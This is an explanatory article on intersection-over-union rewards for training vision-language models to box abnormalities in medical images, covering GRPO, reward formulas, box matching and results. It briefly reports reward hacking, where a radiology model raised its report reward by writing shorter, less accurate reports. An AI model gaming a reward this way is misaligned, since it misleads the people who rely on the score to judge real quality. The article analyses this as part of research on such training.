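# Using bounding-box overlap as a reinforcement learning reward for locating abnormalities in medical images

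## What is rewarded when a model draws a box around an abnormality?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Several research groups now train such models to locate findings in medical images. For example, the model receives a chest X-ray and a few words naming a finding, and answers with a bounding box, a rectangle that encloses one region of the image. The training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score for a box is usually based on intersection over union (IoU), which measures how much the model's box overlaps a reference box that an annotator drew or that was derived from an annotation.

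The method combines two older ideas. IoU is a standard measure in object detection, and reinforcement learning against computed scores had its best-known successes in mathematics and programming. In *MedGround-R1*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) present their system as the first to use reinforcement learning to locate described regions in medical images, so the medical literature on the subject is young.

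### A box written as text

A box is defined by four numbers, usually the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges in that order, measured from the top left corner of the image. For example, [55, 218, 255, 349] is a rectangle that runs from 55 to 255 pixels across and from 218 to 349 pixels down. A conventional object detector has a dedicated output that produces these numbers as continuous quantities. Most vision-language models have no such output. They turn the image into a series of vectors and then write the whole answer, including any coordinates, one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single digit). Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

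Models write box coordinates in different formats. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that several medical systems build on, writes pixel positions digit by digit, so 1921 takes four tokens. Other models rescale every image to a grid numbered from 0 to 999, and some of these give each value its own token. A box then takes four tokens, compared with fifteen when the model writes out digits and separators.

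Whatever the format, a program has to extract the box's coordinates from the model's output before the box can be scored. Xu and colleagues use pattern matching to find four whole numbers in square brackets inside the part of the output that the model has marked as its answer.

### Grounding, and the three tasks that share the name

Grounding means locating the image region that a phrase or finding refers to. Xu and colleagues give the example "enlarged lymph node near the left lung". To ground it, a model needs to recognise a lymph node, judge that it is enlarged, and know where the left lung is, which appears on the right-hand side of a standard frontal chest X-ray.

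In anatomy grounding, the text names a body part, which appears in almost every image in roughly the same place. In abnormality grounding, the text names a type of finding, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung, and the image may contain one, several or none. In phrase grounding, the text is an excerpt from a radiology report, and it often includes a location or a description of severity that narrows the search.

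The three tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a chest X-ray model called RadVLM on all three. Before any reinforcement learning on these tasks, it scored 82.1 on anatomy and 44.2 on abnormalities, on a scale to 100 that counts a box as correct when its IoU with a reference box exceeds 0.5. On phrases, it scored 84.6 with one dataset and 59.0 with another. The comparison is rough because the images and annotators differ between tests, but it is reason enough to check which task a grounding result concerns, since a model that can box a lung may not be able to box a nodule in it.

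Six datasets recur in this field:

- **ChestX-ray8** is a large collection of chest X-rays for diagnosing eight common diseases, and 984 of its images have hand-labelled boxes.
- **MS-CXR** has 1,153 combinations of a chest X-ray, a phrase and a box, on images from the hospital collection MIMIC-CXR.
- **VinDr-CXR** consists of chest X-rays from Vietnamese hospitals on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities.
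- **PadChest-GR** has chest X-rays from Spain, with boxes for individual findings from their reports.
- **Chest ImaGenome** adds boxes for anatomical regions to MIMIC-CXR images; software placed most of them.
- **DeepLesion** is a set of CT scans from the US National Institutes of Health, with boxes around lesions that radiologists had measured in their routine work.

### Intersection over union, worked on a heel

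IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover between them:

IoU = shared area / (area of box A + area of box B − shared area)

Identical boxes score 1. Boxes that do not touch score 0, whether they lie a pixel apart or in opposite corners of the image.

*MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with all its coordinates. The image is an X-ray of a foot, and the prompt asks for a box around the calcaneus, the heel bone. The target is an anatomical structure rather than an abnormality, but the arithmetic would be the same for a tumour. The reference box, [55, 218, 255, 349], is 200 pixels wide and 131 high, with an area of 26,200 square pixels. Two models responded to the prompt, one trained with a fixed overlap threshold and the other with a threshold that rises during training.

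| Model's box | Its area | Area shared with the reference | Total area covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [80, 215, 470, 460] (fixed pass mark) | 95,550 | 22,925 | 98,825 | 0.23 |
| [79, 218, 250, 346] (rising pass mark) | 21,888 | 21,888 | 26,200 | 0.84 |

The low-scoring box locates the heel and contains 87.5% of the reference box, slightly more than the 83.5% that the high-scoring box contains. It scores low because its area is more than three and a half times that of the reference box, and the excess increases the denominator of IoU. The high-scoring box lies entirely inside the reference box and loses points only for what it leaves out, mainly a strip 24 pixels wide on the left. IoU therefore penalizes both excess and missed area, so a model gets little reward for boxing half the image to be safe, at least when the target is small compared with that half.

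Researchers commonly treat an IoU of 0.5 as the threshold for a correct box, which is more forgiving than it may sound. A box of exactly the right size still scores 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds. For the heel, that is a shift of about 67 pixels.

### Why copying reference answers ignores geometry

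The usual way to teach a model to write boxes is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce reference answers token by token. The loss for each reference token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the sum of these losses. The sum does not depend on which positions in the image the tokens represent.

The right edge of the heel box is at 255. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of only 10% at one position, puts the other 90% on a single wrong digit, and gets every other digit right. If the doubtful digit is the last one and the model favours a 4, the edge lands at 254 and the box still has an IoU of 0.995 with the reference. If it is the first digit and the model favours a 1, the edge lands at 155, the box loses half its width and the IoU drops to 0.5. The loss at the doubtful digit is about 2.3 in both cases, although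 the first error moves the edge by 1 pixel and the second moves it by 100.

Papers on predicting boxes often object that comparing coordinates as text ignores how far apart they are. *Structuring GUI Elements through Vision Language Models* (2025), a paper on finding buttons and menus on screens, gives the example of a true coordinate of 0.88. A text metric rates 0.58 and 0.85 as equally wrong, since each differs from 0.88 by one digit. Gundersen and colleagues make the same point about chest X-rays, where supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match strings of coordinates although the aim is overlap.

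Jiang and colleagues point out a second defect of supervised fine-tuning, which matters when an image can contain several findings. During training, the model always continues from the preceding part of the reference answer rather than its own output. The reference answer also fixes the number of boxes, so the model gets no practice in deciding when to stop. When it later generates answers on its own, it may omit objects or box the same one repeatedly with slightly shifted coordinates.

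The token-by-token loss ignores space, but with enough examples a model can still learn which numbers go with which places. Jiang and colleagues used 22 million training samples for their supervised stage. Token-by-token training can also be improved. *IoU-PD* (2026) gives the hundreds digit of a coordinate more weight than the tens digit, and the tens digit more than the ones. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tokens for the hundreds, tens and ones on each axis. Before any reinforcement learning, this raised the average IoU on a benchmark of everyday photographs to 72.4 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for a carefully tuned model with one token per coordinate value. Part of the problem is therefore how coordinates are written. But the loss still scores tokens even with the better notation, so Zhu and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage.

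### Reinforcement learning with a computed reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer of its own instead of copying the reference answer. A program then extracts the box and compares it with the reference box, and the resulting number is the reward. In the simplest case the reward is the IoU itself, though many systems use a formula to convert the IoU into a reward. Because the reward applies to the finished answer, an error in the hundreds digit of a coordinate now lowers it far more than an error in the ones digit. The model also decides how many boxes to write, so a reward can penalize missing and extra boxes.

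Training requires a rule for turning rewards into changes to the model. Many current methods are based on proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which makes an output more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO also removes the incentive to shift the output's probability beyond a set margin, for instance 20%, in one round of updates. The expected score is estimated by a value function, a second network that is trained alongside the model and, for language models, is typically of similar size.

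Most of the medical systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses less memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO estimates the expected score by averaging the scores of several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a value function. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this removes one of the three sets of model weights that would otherwise be kept in memory. One training step on one image works as follows.

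1. The model answers the same question about the same image several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Xu and colleagues drew four answers per question, Gundersen and colleagues eight, and DeepSeek's mathematics model sixty-four.
2. A program reads the box out of each answer and computes its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer its advantage, the measure of how far it lies above or below its group.
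4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage, within PPO's margin. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of itself.

In symbols, for an answer with reward r in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G:

advantage = (r − mean of r₁ … r_G) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

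If a model samples four boxes with IoUs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and the reward is the IoU, the average reward is 0.2625. The standard deviation is about 0.129 with the formula Yang and colleagues use, which divides by the number of answers.

| Reward (IoU) | Difference from the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.1625 | −1.26 |
| 0.20 | −0.0625 | −0.48 |
| 0.30 | 0.0375 | 0.29 |
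| 0.45 | 0.1875 | 1.45 |

None of these boxes would count as correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Training still pushes the model towards the last two, because the advantage only compares each box with the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so IoUs of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045 would give the same four advantages, apart from the effect of a small constant that some implementations add to the denominator. GRPO cannot use a group in which every answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

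The basic form of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including any explanation that the model writes before the box. If the box is good, training also reinforces the explanation, whether or not it affected where the model placed the box.

### What the program verifies

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can check the answer against something known. A clear example is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which rewarded mathematics answers that matched the known result and computer programs that passed prepared tests. For these tasks, the developers avoided using a neural network trained to judge answers because they had found such judges prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward by behaviour that does not serve the reward's purpose. A model tries many answers during training, so if a judge overrates some peculiar kind of answer, the model will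 tend to find it.

Radiology models can also earn a higher reward by writing worse reports. Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM to write reports as well, and in one run the reward was RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings and relations in the model's report with those in the radiologist's. The score rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93, and agreement with the radiologist's report on a standard list of diagnostic labels fell from 49.0 to 34.1. The reward probably favored short reports because they contain fewer statements that can fail to match.

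Overlap is safer than this in one respect, because IoU is calculated from eight numbers, four for each box, with no learned judge to mislead. But the calculation treats the reference box as correct, and that box records where one annotator or procedure put the edges of something that may have no sharp edges. Yang and colleagues list blurred boundaries and low contrast among the differences between medical images and photographs. The answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, does not depend on who wrote the answer key, and a proof can settle disputes about it.

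The reference boxes often come from other kinds of annotation. Yang and colleagues derived theirs from outlines and region annotations in datasets that were not made for grounding. Xu and colleagues cut MS-CXR from 1,153 examples to 890 so that every phrase would have exactly one box, and for ChestX-ray8 they used the name of the disease as the phrase. These steps are reasonable, but each one affects what counts as the right answer.

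Suppose a second reader had boxed the same heel with a margin ten pixels wider on every side, [45, 208, 265, 359]. A model that reproduced this reader's box exactly would score 0.79 against the published reference, less than the 0.84 for the box that cut off a strip of the heel on the left.

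## How is box overlap turned into a reward?

Medical imaging researchers used overlap rewards before vision-language models existed. In 2017, Maicas, Carneiro and colleagues trained an agent to search three-dimensional breast scans for lesions, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Breast Lesion Detection from DCE-MRI*. The agent started with a box that filled 75% of the breast region, and at each step it could shift, enlarge or shrink the box, or stop. A move earned +1 if it increased the box's overlap with the lesion and −1 if it decreased it. Stopping earned +10 if the overlap was at least 0.2 and −10 otherwise. Maicas and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. Dice and IoU always rank boxes in the same order, but Dice is higher for partial overlap, so the Dice threshold of 0.2 corresponds to an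 IoU of only 0.11.

That agent received a reward after every move, so a simple positive or negative reward was enough to guide it. A vision-language model writes all its coordinates in one answer and usually receives a single reward at the end. The formula for that reward matters more, and what is called an IoU reward is calculated quite differently from paper to paper.

### UMed-LVLM and its three rewards

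*Improving Medical Large Vision-Language Models with Abnormal-Aware Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Shen, January 2025) presented UMed-LVLM, a model for diagnosis. The boxes were meant to make it attend to the right part of the image. The training and test data came from 5,817 images in five collections, which cover CT lesions, kidney stones, chest X-rays, tuberculosis and endoscopy. For each image, OpenAI's GPT-4V received the correct diagnosis and the position of the abnormality, and wrote an explanation linking the two.

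Training began with supervised fine-tuning on these explanations. The second stage was reinforcement learning with a variant of PPO. The reward had three parts.

The Abnormal Localization Reward is the IoU between the model's box and the reference box.

The Vision Relevance Reward adds up the model's attention weights between tokens that name the abnormality and image patches inside the abnormal region. These weights set how strongly each token draws on each patch. But the printed formula divides each weight by the total over the abnormal patches only, so each token's shares add up to 1 wherever the model attends, and the reward just counts the tokens that name an abnormality. Zhou and colleagues presumably meant to divide by the total over all patches, which would make the reward rise as attention moved into the abnormal region.

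The relevance term adds an advantage to a language model's score of the answer's relevance. This is also odd, because PPO normally computes the advantage from the reward instead of adding it to the reward.

The three parts are summed as follows, where the group is the set of answers to the same question:

reward = relevance term + IoU / (best IoU in the group) + attention score / (best attention score in the group)

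The two divisions put overlap and attention on the same scale, each with a maximum of 1. The best box in a group therefore gets a localization reward of 1, even if its overlap is small. For example, four answers with IoUs of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 get rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and so do four answers with IoUs of 0.80, 0.32, 0.16 and 0. This is defensible because it preserves a usable signal on images where every box is poor, but it means the reward doesn't distinguish a group of poor boxes from a group of good ones. If every box misses, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

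GRPO also ignores the scale of the rewards in a group, but it gets no training signal when they are all equal. By contrast, if all four boxes have an IoU of 0.05, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives each the full localization reward of 1. Whether training then reinforces those boxes depends on the score that PPO's value function predicted.

MedGround-R1 came six months after UMed-LVLM, so Xu and colleagues' claim that MedGround-R1 was the first system of its kind holds only in a narrow sense. MedGround-R1 produces the box as its final output, whereas UMed-LVLM drew boxes to help make a diagnosis.

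### Formulas for a single box

BoxMed-RL, from April 2025, also predates MedGround-R1. Jing, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reason like a radiologist*, built it to write chest X-ray reports, starting from a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Its training has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,772 short chains of reasoning, each of which leads from a finding to a disease category and then to an anatomical region.
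2. GRPO with an overlap reward, on sentences paired with boxes. The pairs come from MS-CXR and from LATTE-CXR, a larger collection with 13,751 boxes.
3. Supervised training on ordinary reports. This step changes only a small add-on to the model and leaves the weights from the first two steps frozen.

When Jing and colleagues left out the second step, the reports' score for agreement with radiologists on diagnostic labels fell from 0.466 to 0.401. This is a sizeable drop, but the second step supplies thousands of extra examples as well as a reward, and it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed.

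The overlap reward in BoxMed-RL is nearly the raw IoU. According to the formula in the text, the reward equals the box's IoU if that exceeds 0.3 and is zero otherwise. The paper's algorithm listing omits this threshold, so it is unclear which version trained the model.

MedGround-R1 uses a threshold reward, which is 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward in its method, VRFT-Aug. In VRFT-Aug, the reference box marks only a coarse anatomical region, because the aim is to teach the model where to look before it classifies the image.

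*A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (Hou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward for FOLTMed, a general medical model, as a linear function of IoU: 1.5 × IoU − 0.5.

| IoU | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IoU | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| IoU with a floor at 0.3 (BoxMed-RL) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
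| Threshold at 0.5 (MedGround-R1, VRFT-Aug) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 × IoU − 0.5 (FOLTMed) | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.005 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 1 |

GRPO converts these numbers into advantages before using them to update the model. For example, four sampled boxes might have IoUs of 0.10, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.95.

| IoU | Advantage with raw IoU | Advantage with threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.37 | −1 |
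| 0.49 | −0.07 | −1 |
| 0.51 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 1 |

With the raw IoU as the reward, training moves the model towards the box at 0.95 and away from the box at 0.10, while the boxes at 0.49 and 0.51 have almost no effect. With the threshold, training pushes the model as hard towards the box at 0.51 as towards the one at 0.95, and as hard away from the box at 0.49 as from the one at 0.10. Yet the boxes at 0.49 and 0.51 may differ by only a pixel or two, which is less than the likely disagreement between two annotators.

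The argument for using a threshold is that the reward then matches the evaluation metric. Xu and colleagues report the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5, and they reward boxes that meet the same threshold. However, they also report the average IoU, and their reward doesn't increase when a box that already passes gets better. Gundersen and colleagues reject a threshold because they want a reward that gives partial credit for close matches and has no sudden jumps.

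FOLTMed's linear map, 1.5 × IoU − 0.5, trains the model in the same way as raw IoU, except that each step is 1.5 times as large. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of boxes, which removes the −0.5, so giving a negative score to boxes with an IoU below one third has no effect within the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also remove the factor of 1.5, but Hou and colleagues use a version of GRPO without that division.

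The constant does matter when some answers in the group contain no box. If the reference has a lesion and the model draws no box, FOLTMed's box reward is fixed at −0.2. A box with an IoU of 0.2 receives the same reward, so a box with less overlap scores worse than no box on this reward alone.

The reference boxes for FOLTMed are also unusual because ChatGPT 5.2 generated them. Hou and colleagues had it write about a million questions and answers, boxes included, from published clinical cases. A second model revised the questions and answers, and three models voted on which to keep. A high IoU during training therefore mainly shows that the predicted box agrees with another model's box.

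Every formula in the table gives a near miss the same reward as a distant one. *MedMO* (2026), a general medical model, instead bases its box reward on generalized IoU, which keeps falling as the boxes move apart.

### Several boxes, and how to pair them

A chest X-ray can show several findings, and a model can list its boxes in any order, so the model's boxes must be matched to the reference boxes before their overlaps are added up. Gundersen and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, to pair the boxes so that their total IoU is as high as possible.

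For a small example, take four boxes of the same size, each 120 pixels wide, placed in one row. The reference boxes start 70 and 140 pixels from the left edge of the image, and the model's boxes start at 30 and 100. The IoUs are:

| | Reference A (starts at 70) | Reference B (starts at 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's box 1 (starts at 30) | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Model's box 2 (starts at 100) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

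Pairing box 1 with A and box 2 with B gives a total overlap of 1.00, while pairing box 1 with B and box 2 with A gives 0.64. The Hungarian algorithm selects the first pairing because its total is higher, even though it leaves out the largest single overlap in the table, 0.60. A greedy method, which takes the best remaining pair each time, would start with the 0.60 pair and then have to use the 0.04 pair. Five boxes on each side can be paired in 120 ways, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

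The next step is to turn the matched pairs into one reward. Gundersen and colleagues adapt F1, a common score for detection tasks:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In ordinary F1, each correct box counts as one true positive. In their soft-F1 reward, a matched box counts in proportion to its IoU, an unmatched box from the model is a false positive, and an unmatched reference box is a false negative. The paper explains this in words only, and the words fit two formulas. Let S be the total IoU of the matched pairs:

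soft-F1 = 2S / (number of model's boxes + number of reference boxes)

soft-F1 = 2S / (2S + number of unmatched boxes on both sides)

The two formulas give very different results when there is one predicted box and one reference box. The formula that counts all boxes gives the plain IoU. The formula that counts only unmatched boxes gives 2S / 2S, which is 1 for any overlap, so a box that clipped the corner of a lesion would get the full reward. Gundersen and colleagues wanted smooth feedback on how well boxes align, so they almost certainly mean the formula that counts all boxes. For the four boxes above, it gives 2 × 1.00 / 4, or 0.50.

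Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, use a similar reward to detect pests in photographs of crops. They did not test it on medical images, but nothing in the formula is specific to insects:

reward = S / (number of model's boxes or number of reference boxes, whichever is larger)

The TARS reward equals soft-F1 for the same pairing when the model and the reference have the same number of boxes, and is lower when the numbers differ. If the model draws three boxes for a single lesion and the best has an IoU of 0.8, soft-F1 is 0.40 and the TARS reward is 0.27. Park and colleagues also pair the boxes greedily, and only when the model has named the right class. If all four boxes in the earlier example, two predicted and two reference, had the same class, the TARS reward would be 0.64 / 2, or 0.32, compared with 0.50 for soft-F1, and the difference would come entirely from the pairing.

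Some systems ask for boxes around named anatomical regions, so a program can match the boxes by name and average the IoUs. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a reward, based on the mean IoU across the regions that the model predicts.

A plain average lets common regions dominate training. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ARIVE, a model that inspects regions of a chest X-ray one after another before it writes the report. Its grounding reward gives more weight to regions that are rare in the data. The boxes come from Chest ImaGenome, which covers 29 anatomical regions. As an illustration, suppose one region is four times as common as another, and the model scores an IoU of 0.9 on the common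 region and 0.3 on the rare one. The plain average is 0.60. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, the average is (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 5, or 0.42, and most of the reward the model can still gain comes from improving on the rare region.

Park and colleagues also favour rare classes, but they multiply the advantage rather than the reward. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so doubling the reward of every answer about an image would change nothing. Weights like ARIVE's still have an effect when they shift the balance between regions of one image, but a weight that applies to a whole image has to come after the normalization. In TARS, this weight is larger for rarer classes and for classes on which the model made more errors before reinforcement learning. It never falls below 1, so common classes keep their ordinary advantages.

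### The format reward

Many systems add a format reward so the model learns to write boxes that a program can read. In MedGround-R1, this reward is 1 if the model writes a marked section of reasoning followed by a marked answer with a readable box, and 0 otherwise. BoxMed-RL has a similar all-or-nothing reward for the marked sections.

When Xu and colleagues removed the format reward, average IoU on MS-CXR fell from 79.0 to 61.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, and some answers no longer followed the required pattern. Part of this 18-point drop therefore probably comes from unreadable answers rather than worse box placement. The format reward also did not teach location by itself, since average IoU fell to 2.7 when they removed the overlap reward but kept the format reward and a score from an image-text model called MedCLIP.

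Other groups don't use a format reward. Park and colleagues score an unreadable answer zero and add no bonus for a readable one, because supervised fine-tuning had already taught their model the format. Gundersen and colleagues also start from a fine-tuned model, and they give zero when a version that writes out its reasoning first gives no final answer. Xu and colleagues used GRPO as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning, so their model had to learn the format from the reward. This may explain why removing the format reward did so much damage.

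A reward of zero is a penalty only if other answers score higher. Gundersen and colleagues use a reward for written reports that is often negative, so a missing report given zero would often have scored higher than a written one. They therefore give a missing report −3.

Besides checking format, FOLTMed's format reward deducts 0.6 for answers under five words, adds 0.3 for answers of 20 to 300 words, and penalizes repetition. It also adds 0.1 when the answer and the reference both contain a box, and deducts 0.15 when only the reference contains one.

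### How the terms of a sum compete

MedGround-R1 and BoxMed-RL add their rewards, and GRPO then normalizes the total. Each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, which changes during training.

Suppose the reward is the raw IoU plus a format reward of 0 or 1, and three of the four sampled answers are readable, with IoUs of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows the advantages when the fourth answer is a readable box with an IoU of 0.25, and when it is unreadable and gets a total reward of 0.

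| Answer | Advantage if the fourth is readable | Advantage if the fourth is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.35 | −0.45 | 0.42 |
| IoU 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| IoU 0.55 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Fourth answer | −1.34 | −1.72 |

With one unreadable answer in the group, training reinforces the box at 0.35 instead of discouraging it. The unreadable answer also narrows the gap between the three boxes, so the model learns less about location from the group. Once every answer is readable, they all receive the same format reward, and subtracting the average cancels it. The format reward therefore dominates only while the model makes format errors, which is roughly what one would want.

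A smaller weight on format reduces this effect. In a version of VRFT-Aug for grading disease severity, Yang, Yu and colleagues weight accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1. With those weights, the box at 0.35 in the group with the unreadable answer would have an advantage of 0.16 instead of 0.42. The advantage would still be positive because the unreadable answer also loses its overlap reward.

Terms that reward the content of the answer do not drop out in this way. FOLTMed gives the box reward a weight of 0.3, the format reward 0.2, and a reward for mentioning the key clinical concepts 0.5. Raising a box's IoU from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 0.18 to the total. Mentioning all of the key concepts instead of half of them adds 0.5, if the concept reward rises linearly from −1 to 1. An answer with all the concepts and a poor box can therefore easily outscore one with a good box and some concepts missing. This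 may suit a model meant mainly to answer questions, but a rising total is weak evidence that the boxes are improving.

The reward terms can also shift each other's break-even points. Under FOLTMed's box reward alone, a box must reach an IoU of 0.2 to score better than no box. The format reward adds a bonus for including a box and a deduction for omitting one, so the break-even IoU for the weighted sum of both terms falls to about 0.09. Working out when the model should omit a box therefore requires the total reward.

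UMed-LVLM's formula also does not fix how much box overlap contributes to the total reward. Division caps the overlap and attention rewards at 1 each, but the relevance term has no such cap.

One way to limit the competition is to train for each aim separately. Gundersen and colleagues ran GRPO once for reports and once for boxes, so the two rewards were never added together. Jing and colleagues trained on boxes first, then froze those weights before teaching the model to write fluent reports. The first approach produces two models, and the second depends on how well the add-on trained for reports uses what the frozen model learned about location.

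Another way is to make one reward depend on another. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, a factual reward for the description of a region counts only if the box for that region reaches a set IoU. A correct sentence about the wrong place therefore earns no factual reward, whereas it would earn the full factual reward if the two rewards were simply added. The experiments compared thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Higher thresholds left fewer training examples with a positive reward, especially early on, and made training less stable. In a separate test, the model performed about as well with the spatial reward alone as with both rewards, so the factual reward seems to have added little in that system.

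## Does training on overlap make models better at locating abnormalities?

An overlap reward greatly improves a model that has never trained on bounding boxes in medical images, but it adds much less after supervised fine-tuning on a large number of them. Gundersen and colleagues tested both cases in December 2025 with the same reward and test sets.

### One reward, two starting points

Gundersen and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose open model with 8 billion parameters, and created RadVLM by supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples. Each example paired a frontal chest X-ray with a question and answer or a longer conversation, and the set covered reports, diagnostic labels and boxes. The researchers then trained both Qwen3-VL and RadVLM for 300 steps with GRPO and the soft-F1 reward. Each step used 512 prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt, so each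 run produced about 1.2 million scored answers to about 154,000 prompts.

They report mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 (mAP@0.5). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5 with a reference box that no other prediction has already matched. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of reference boxes that the model finds. Average precision summarizes precision across levels of recall, and mAP is usually its mean over the target categories.

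Calculating average precision normally requires ranking the boxes by confidence score. Vision-language models usually output boxes without these scores, so Yang and colleagues considered the metric inapplicable to their own model. The scores below are useful for comparing these models with each other, but not with a conventional detector.

| Model | Abnormalities (VinDr-CXR) | Anatomy (Chest ImaGenome) | Phrases (MS-CXR) | Phrases (PadChest-GR) |
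|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL after GRPO | 36.0 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| RadVLM | 44.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM after GRPO | 45.9 | 84.5 | 87.9 | 63.0 |

Qwen3-VL gained 31 points on abnormalities but still ended 8 points below RadVLM's score before GRPO. RadVLM gained only 1.7 points on abnormalities, its smallest gain on any of the four tests, although it had the most room to improve there. It gained more on phrases, which often include a location.

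The 1.7 points are also hard to interpret. Gundersen and colleagues give no margin of error for them, and they did not compare GRPO with further supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The choice of base model mattered more. An earlier RadVLM, built on an older model, scored 34.6 on abnormalities, so the rebuilt version was already 9.6 points better before GRPO. (On anatomy the rebuilt version was worse, at 82.1 compared with 85.8.)

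Some of Qwen3-VL's large gain may come from learning the answer format. The test prompt asked the untrained model for coordinates between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, and a general model may have been trained to use a different convention. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) found that the convention can matter a lot. They tested Qwen3.5, a later model from the same family, on sequences of medical images. Its largest version had an average IoU of 4.4 out of 100 when they read its coordinates as pixels, and a still poor 13.3 in a separate run where they read them as positions on a grid from 0 to 1000.

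The anatomy scores suggest the same thing. A general model can probably locate the lungs roughly, yet Qwen3-VL scored only 11.1 before training and 79.0 after. I suspect it learned a good deal about how boxes are drawn in this dataset, as well as about anatomy.

### Few examples: MedGround-R1

Supervised fine-tuning looks much weaker in MedGround-R1. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on MS-CXR with each method and compared the results after different numbers of steps.

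| Training | Steps | Average IoU | Boxes with IoU above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 | 68.65 | 74.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3,000 | 56.26 | 67.50 |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 64.25 | 73.86 |
| GRPO | 3,000 | 70.58 | 75.61 |
| GRPO | 5,000 | 77.58 | 81.09 |

Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall under supervised fine-tuning to overfitting. They had only 890 examples for training and testing together. If the supervised runs used the paper's batch settings, 3,000 steps would be nearly seven passes through all 890, even on a single GPU. A developer who saw the score falling would stop early, so it is fairer to compare the best results, 68.65 and 77.58. The best supervised score could be higher than the one reported, because the paper gives no score before step 1,000.

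Part of the remaining 9-point gap comes from a reward based on an image-text model, which the GRPO runs used alongside the overlap reward. The full system, which also writes boxes into its reasoning, scored 79.0 with that reward and 72.1 without it. BiRD, an earlier supervised method that Xu and colleagues retrained on the same base model, scored 73.3. So on this dataset, GRPO with only the overlap and format rewards did about as well as the best supervised method.

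The test is narrow because every phrase has exactly one box, so the model never has to determine whether a finding is present or how many boxes to draw. The test set is also small. If it were a fifth of the 890 examples, it would have 178 images, and a score of 80% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

ChestX-ray8 is a harder test of locating abnormalities because the prompt gives only the name of the disease. There, 62.2% of MedGround-R1's boxes had an IoU above 0.5, compared with 50.1% for BiRD, and the average IoU was 53.1 versus 48.2. This is better evidence that the whole system helps locate abnormalities, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of training methods on this dataset.

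### Where supervised fine-tuning won

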